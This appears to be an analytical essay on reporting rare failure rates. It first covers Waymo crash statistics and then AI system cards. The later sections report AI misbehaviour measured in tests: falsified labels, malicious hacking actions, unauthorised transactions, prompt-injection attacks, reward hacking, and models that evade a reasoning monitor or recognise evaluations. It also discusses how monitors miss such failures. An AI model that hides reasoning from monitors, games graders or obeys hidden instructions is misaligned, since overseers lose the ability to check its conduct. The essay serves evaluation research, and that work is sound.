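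Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the 82% reduction, but weaker evidence about the additional reduction in serious injuries, which is based on three crashes.

For fatal crashes, Waymo cites simulations instead. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the reduction extends to deaths, but these reconstructions include only the kinds of crash that human drivers have already had.

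### Matching the human benchmark

Waymo takes its human benchmark from state police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then divides each area into small cells and weights them by where its own cars drive:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in cell i) × (human crash rate in cell i).

This is the same reweighting that evaluators use for covariate shift. Downtown streets have more crashes per mile than suburban ones, so a fleet that drives mostly downtown gets a higher benchmark. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more at night than people do, its benchmark is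 somewhat too low.

The fleet's rate and the human benchmark must also both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

Waymo also raises its any-injury benchmark to account for unreported crashes, because NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not apply the correction to its airbag-deployment and serious-injury benchmarks, so those reductions may be slightly understated.

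Changing the comparison drivers has made less difference. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles. It had 88% and 86% fewer property-damage claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo with Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and Waymo had a lower crash rate over its first million or so driverless miles there.

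The choice of area can matter much more. Teoh and colleagues also excluded freeways, but they used each city's whole urbanized area and did not correct for unreported crashes.

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS study | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Waymo's benchmark relative to the IIHS study's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.4 times |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.4 times |
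| Austin | 1.44 | 3.25 | 2.3 times |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 6.71 | 5.2 times |

Waymo's correction for unreported crashes multiplies its benchmark by about 1.5, which is enough to explain the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, a factor of 3.6 remains after the correction. The IIHS area there includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the city itself during the study. The two analyses also cover different years, but human driving probably did not change enough to explain much of the remaining factor.

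Differences in roads can also make the ratio misleading. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than the IIHS benchmark for human drivers, partly because the benchmark includes quieter roads. Across all the cities, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

A system can also look safer than it is because of the roads it is used on. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on other roads, and 30% of all driving is on motorways. A driver-assistance feature that has no effect on safety, but gets 90% of its use on motorways, would have 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.1 for all driving, so it would seem to prevent 58% of crashes.

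### Differences between cities

The table below gives the reductions from both analyses. Waymo's figures run to June 2026, and the IIHS figures to December 2024.

| Area | Any injury, Waymo (95% interval) | Airbag in any vehicle, Waymo | Serious crashes, actual and expected, Waymo | All police-reportable crashes, IIHS study | Injury crashes, IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% (62% to 78%) | 77% | 1 and 10 | 76% | 82% |
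| San Francisco | 90% (87% to 93%) | 84% | 2 and 33 | 35% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% (55% to 74%) | 77% | 0 and 10 | 71% | 78% |
| Austin | 84% (71% to 92%) | 90% | 0 and 4 | 3% increase | No Waymo injury crashes |
| Atlanta | 87% (74% to 95%) | 92% | 0 and 2 | Not studied | Not studied |

Waymo's any-injury crash rate relative to human drivers varies between cities by far more than sampling error would explain. The ratio is 3.5 times as high in Los Angeles as in San Francisco. But almost all of this variation comes from the human benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 crashes per million miles. Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86, and chance alone would produce that much variation about one time in five.

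Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was a much better predictor of its rate in Los Angeles than its percentage reduction relative to human drivers. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Applying the San Francisco reduction to the human rate in Los Angeles would have predicted 0.25.

The reductions in airbag crashes vary less between cities, from 77% to 92%, and the differences are within sampling error. Police and hospitals may record injuries differently from city to city, which would affect injury rates but not airbag deployments. San Francisco may also have more pedestrians and cyclists, who are often injured in crashes where no airbag deploys. The published rates don't show how much each factor contributes.

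Differences in crash reporting also affect the IIHS comparison. Of the three largest cities, San Francisco has the smallest reduction in the IIHS study's all-crash column but the largest in Waymo's any-injury column. About 53% of recorded human crashes around San Francisco involved an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that police around San Francisco record a smaller share of minor crashes. Arizona requires a report for damage above $300, and California for damage above $1,000. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, the reductions in the three cities were similar, at 76% to 82%, though they were based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

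The 3% increase in Austin is based on two Waymo crashes in about half a million miles, so Waymo's true crash rate there could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the increase as 4%.

There have been too few serious crashes so far to tell whether cities with a larger reduction in ordinary injury crashes also have a larger reduction in serious ones. The 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles is compatible with a true reduction of 63%, and the one in Atlanta doesn't rule out a rate above the human one.

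Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes across all cities was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), a reduction of 68%. They pooled the human data without adjusting for how Waymo divided its miles among the cities. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a reduction of 67%.

### Criticisms and replies

Unreported human crashes are the hardest problem for both analyses. Waymo's 32% correction is a national estimate without a confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ locally. Teoh and colleagues instead read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and kept the 22% they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They call this judgment subjective, but it agreed reasonably well with actual police involvement: police were involved in 68%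 of the crashes they considered reportable and 16% of the rest. For injury crashes, this method and Waymo's correction lead to nearly the same overall reduction, 81% and 82% respectively.

The results apply only to the places and conditions in which Waymo has driven. Neither analysis includes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of a comparison because the company had driven too few miles there. Waymo (2026) included Atlanta, and the reductions in crash rates there were in line with those in the other cities, which is some evidence that the improvement carries over to a new place. Teoh and colleagues still warn against applying their results to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

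Waymo's software and vehicles also changed over the period the crash data covers. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare, and that it assesses each version separately before release. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but these rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, so the difference could be due to chance.

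Waymo's successive updates also show no clear trend. The company reported a reduction in serious crashes of 92% after 170 million miles, 94% after 220 million and 95% after 271 million. All three figures are consistent with a total of three serious crashes, which would mean none occurred in the last 100 million miles. If Waymo's crash rate had not changed, there would still be a 17% chance of that. The latest count could also rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

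Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing new, sensor-laden cars with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the comparison mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. In the insurance comparison with the latest vehicles, the reductions shrank by only two percentage points, which answers much of this objection. But no one has a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in new cars, because the mileage data don't identify them.

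Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. Fixed severity thresholds do omit some of these incidents, such as a stopped car that blocks traffic without causing a crash.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. His researchers had to read every crash description by hand and could calculate rates only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. If a type makes up a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the company compares better with human drivers on that type than on crashes overall. But a company that had twice as many crashes of every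 type as human drivers would have the same mix as they do.

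## What a tail error report needs to state

Teoh and colleagues could check Waymo's safety claims because crash reports, mileage and severity definitions were public. Language model developers publish their failure rates mainly in system cards. To check such a rate, or apply it to a different mix of inputs, a reader needs the severity threshold, the exposure unit, the test distribution, the number of failures and trials, an uncertainty interval and the grader's error rates.

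### What recent system cards give

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gives more of this information for some results than for others. The table covers five of these results, including one from Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attacks.

| Result | Inputs | Unit | Failures and trials | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks | Past tasks by OpenAI employees | Last turn of a task | 34 and 73 in 54,218 | Severity 3 or above, defined with examples |
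| Falsified labels (Apollo) | One simulated research task | Run | 17 in 10,000 and 36 in 100 | Falsifying data labels |
| Attacks on outside targets (AI Security Institute) | Simulated hacking exercises | Run | 60 in 499 and 2 in 500 | A malicious action outside the exercise |
| Office tasks | Tasks designed to invite mistakes | Not stated | Percentages only | Seven kinds of outcome, such as unauthorised transactions |
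| Hidden instructions (Gray Swan) | 1,810 selected attacks | Up to 15 attempts per scenario | Percentages only | A harmful action, such as data theft |

The coding result is the most complete. OpenAI also warns that it reflects use inside the company better than use by customers, whose tasks differ. But the accompanying text gives no interval for the 53% reduction in severe flags, while the card gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

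The text also gives no error rates for the monitor, the model that graded severity. Outside artificial tests of the monitor, every flag it has raised at severity 4, the highest level, was a false positive. If 20 of each model's severe flags in the coding tasks were false, 14 real cases would remain for Astra and 53 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the ratio would fall from 0.47 to 0.26.

Missed cases could move the ratio the other way. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in it. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 and 57, a ratio of 0.70. If it caught only 42% of Astra's, there would be no improvement. OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors can detect many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so the difference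 in detection rates may be smaller for severe failures.

Published counts let readers make their own comparisons. An appendix to the card reports that another new model, GPT-6 Sol, had 42 severe flags in 50,319 replayed tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio is 0.64, with a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.94. GPT-6 Astra's rate is 0.75 times GPT-6 Sol's, but the interval is 0.48 to 1.18, so the data don't show which of the two new models misbehaves less.

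Readers can't make these calculations from the shorter summaries. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports "roughly half as many flags" for Astra in more than 54,000 tasks. The number of tasks makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the precision of the ratio depends on the number of flags, which was 107.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives most of its safety comparisons in words. The model's rate of harmless responses to single messages was "slightly lower" than Claude Opus 5's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Naming the topics that improved and those that got worse is useful, but "slightly lower" is hard to interpret for a rate near 100%, because a fall from 99.9% to 99.8% would double the failure rate.

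Percentages without counts can also hide a change of denominator. In the office tasks that gave no instructions on asking for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0%, but its overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8%. The two rates must cover different sets of tasks, since one kind of failure can't be more common than all kinds together. Astra's rate of destructive actions was 0.0%, but readers can't calculate an upper bound on the true rate without the number of tasks.

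A report also needs to state which version of a test produced each rate. On September 22, OpenAI added results from slightly updated versions of five tests. On one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of trying to get around a refused command was 7.3%, compared with 5% on the original version. Comparing the old model's rate on one version with the new model's rate on the other would give the wrong ratio.

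OpenAI repeatedly states that failure rates on its difficult prompts do not represent ordinary use, but in June 2026 it said that it used those prompts for system cards and launch decisions.

The coding result is a forecast. OpenAI compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol with real use, but the card's change log, which runs to September 29, lists no such comparison for Astra.

### Why aviation and nuclear targets don't transfer directly

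Most of the comparisons above are between a new model and an older one. The ratio of their error rates can't show whether either model is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear engineers instead compare a system's failure rate with a fixed target, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one failure per 1,000 demands for the protection system at Sizewell B.

Such targets need a unit of exposure that stays comparable over time. An hour of flight is much the same from one year to the next, but an agent's task may be a single command or a day's work. If tasks become ten times longer and the failure rate per task stays the same, the rate per hour of work falls by 90%. Severity is also harder to define for AI failures. The loss of an aircraft is a physical event, whereas OpenAI's severity 3 depends on what a reasonable user would strongly object to.

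Unlike reactor faults, attackers adapt to the software they target. Gray Swan's attacks hid instructions in material that the model had to read. Their estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra, about a third of the 27.0% estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The number of attempts probably explains little of this difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. The attacks probably matter more, and a model that meets a target on one set of attacks may miss it on another.

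An engineering target also applies to a component whose surroundings are known. OpenAI runs many of its tests without its production safeguards, so the rates from those tests describe the model rather than the service customers use.

A developer with a narrow product can still set a target the way engineers do. Suppose an airline handles 12 million refund conversations a year and will accept at most six serious failures. Its target is 1 failure in 2 million conversations. By the rule of three, it would need about six million test conversations without a failure to support a claim that it meets that target. The tolerable number of failures is much harder to choose for a general chatbot, because its failures can range from giving a wrong recipe to helping with a weapon.

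Current methods also can't measure rates as low as aviation's. OpenAI says that deployment simulation, in its experiments, can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day in a service with a billion daily messages.

### A complete report entry

The following entry compares two invented versions of the airline's refund assistant, version 4 and version 5.

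| Item | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | Payment wrong by $1,000 or more | Same |
| Exposure unit | One conversation | Same |
| Test distribution | 1 million conversations drawn at random from August | Same conversations |
| Flags from the grader | 1,180 | 1,081 |
| Failures that people confirmed among the flags | 180 | 81 |
| Known failures that the grader caught | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
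| Corrected rate per 100,000 (95% interval) | 20 (17 to 23) | 9.0 (7.2 to 11.2) |
| Relative change (95% interval) | | 0.45 (0.35 to 0.59) |
| Check after release | | Same procedure on the first million conversations |

People checked every flag, which removed about 1,000 false alarms for each version. Dividing the confirmed failures by the grader's 90% sensitivity gives the corrected rates. The 500 known failures for each version came from separate tests in which people read every conversation. The intervals include the uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity, but they assume it is the same for every type of failure.

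The entry also forecasts that people will confirm roughly 55 to 110 version 5 failures in the post-release check if neither the mix of conversations nor the assistant's behaviour changes. A count outside that range would mean something had changed or the test was unrealistic.

The next table divides the corrected rates by failure type. The rates are failures of each type per 100,000 conversations of all types.

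| Type | Share of conversations | Version 4 | Version 5 | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency conversion | 1% | 16 | 4 | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.36) |
| Travel voucher | 0.1% | 1 | 3 | 3.0 (1.4 to 6.4) |
| Everything else | 98.9% | 3 | 2 | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.2) |

Version 5 is much better at currency conversions and worse at voucher bookings. Multiplying each type's failure rate by its share of a different mix of conversations, then adding the results, gives the total failure rate for that mix. In the table below, currency conversions are three times as common in one alternative mix, and voucher bookings are ten times as common in the other.

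| Mix of conversations | Version 4, per 100,000 | Version 5, per 100,000 | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 20 | 9 | 0.45 (0.35 to 0.59) |
| Currency conversions at 3% | 52 | 17 | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.44) |
| Travel vouchers at 1% | 29 | 36 | 1.24 (0.83 to 1.86) |

The headline "55% fewer serious errors" is correct for August, but it understates the improvement if currency conversions triple. If vouchers reach 1% of conversations, the data don't support a claim of fewer serious errors. The best estimate in that case is 24% more, with an interval from 17% fewer to 86% more.

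The company could make the narrower claim that version 5 makes at least 64% fewer serious errors on currency conversions. This holds for all three mixes, as long as the conversions themselves stay similar. For the assistant as a whole, the company could say that version 5 makes fewer serious errors as long as vouchers are less than about 0.65% of conversations. Because the test had few voucher failures, 0.35% would be a safer limit. The company can monitor the share of voucher conversations every day without grading any of them.

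All of these mixes contain only the types of booking that appeared in August, so none of these claims covers a new type.

### The dispute over publishing a single number

A numerical forecast is useful because it can be shown to be wrong. Because OpenAI had forecast a specific rate of calculator hacking by GPT-5.4, it could tell that the forecast was far too low. If it had forecast only a "low" rate, the real rate might have seemed to confirm the forecast, and OpenAI would have had less reason to look for faults in the simulation. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish their forecasts in system cards, along with later comparisons with real use.

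Numbers also let customers compare models. At present, each developer would calculate its rates from its own private traffic, so a difference between two companies' rates could come from their users rather than their models. Using a shared set of public conversations would remove that problem, but it would predict each company's real rates less accurately. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' failures.

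A single number can look more certain than it is. Astra's rate of severe flags, 0.063%, has an exact 95% interval of 0.043% to 0.088% from sampling error alone. The interval doesn't account for mistakes by the monitor or a different mix of tasks, either of which could change the rate by more than sampling error.

A developer can also choose the number that looks best. The refund company could advertise the 67% reduction from the month with many currency conversions, raise the severity threshold or count failures per reply. Committing to these choices before the test prevents this, and Williams and colleagues tried to do so by preregistering their forecasts. A developer could still train a model until the grader stops detecting its failures.

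Similar scores can also mean different things if one model recognises tests more often than another. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Thezvi thinks similar scores indicate that developers are losing ground, because tests are likely to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone can't establish this, but the possibility is a good reason to publish the rate of evaluation awareness next to the failure rate.

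The objections about precision and selective reporting are strongest when a developer publishes only a number, and a full entry answers much of both. Disclosure is a harder problem because more detail can increase the risk. A fraudster could learn from the table of failure types that 3% of voucher conversations with version 5 end in a payment that is wrong by at least $1,000. OpenAI's public summaries of its safeguards already omit information that could help attackers.

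The company could publish the total counts and the ratios under several mixes, replacing the type names with letters. An outside auditor could receive the names and check each type's share of real use. The public would have to trust the auditor on whether the voucher share had passed 0.35%, but anyone could still compare the forecast with the number of failures after release.
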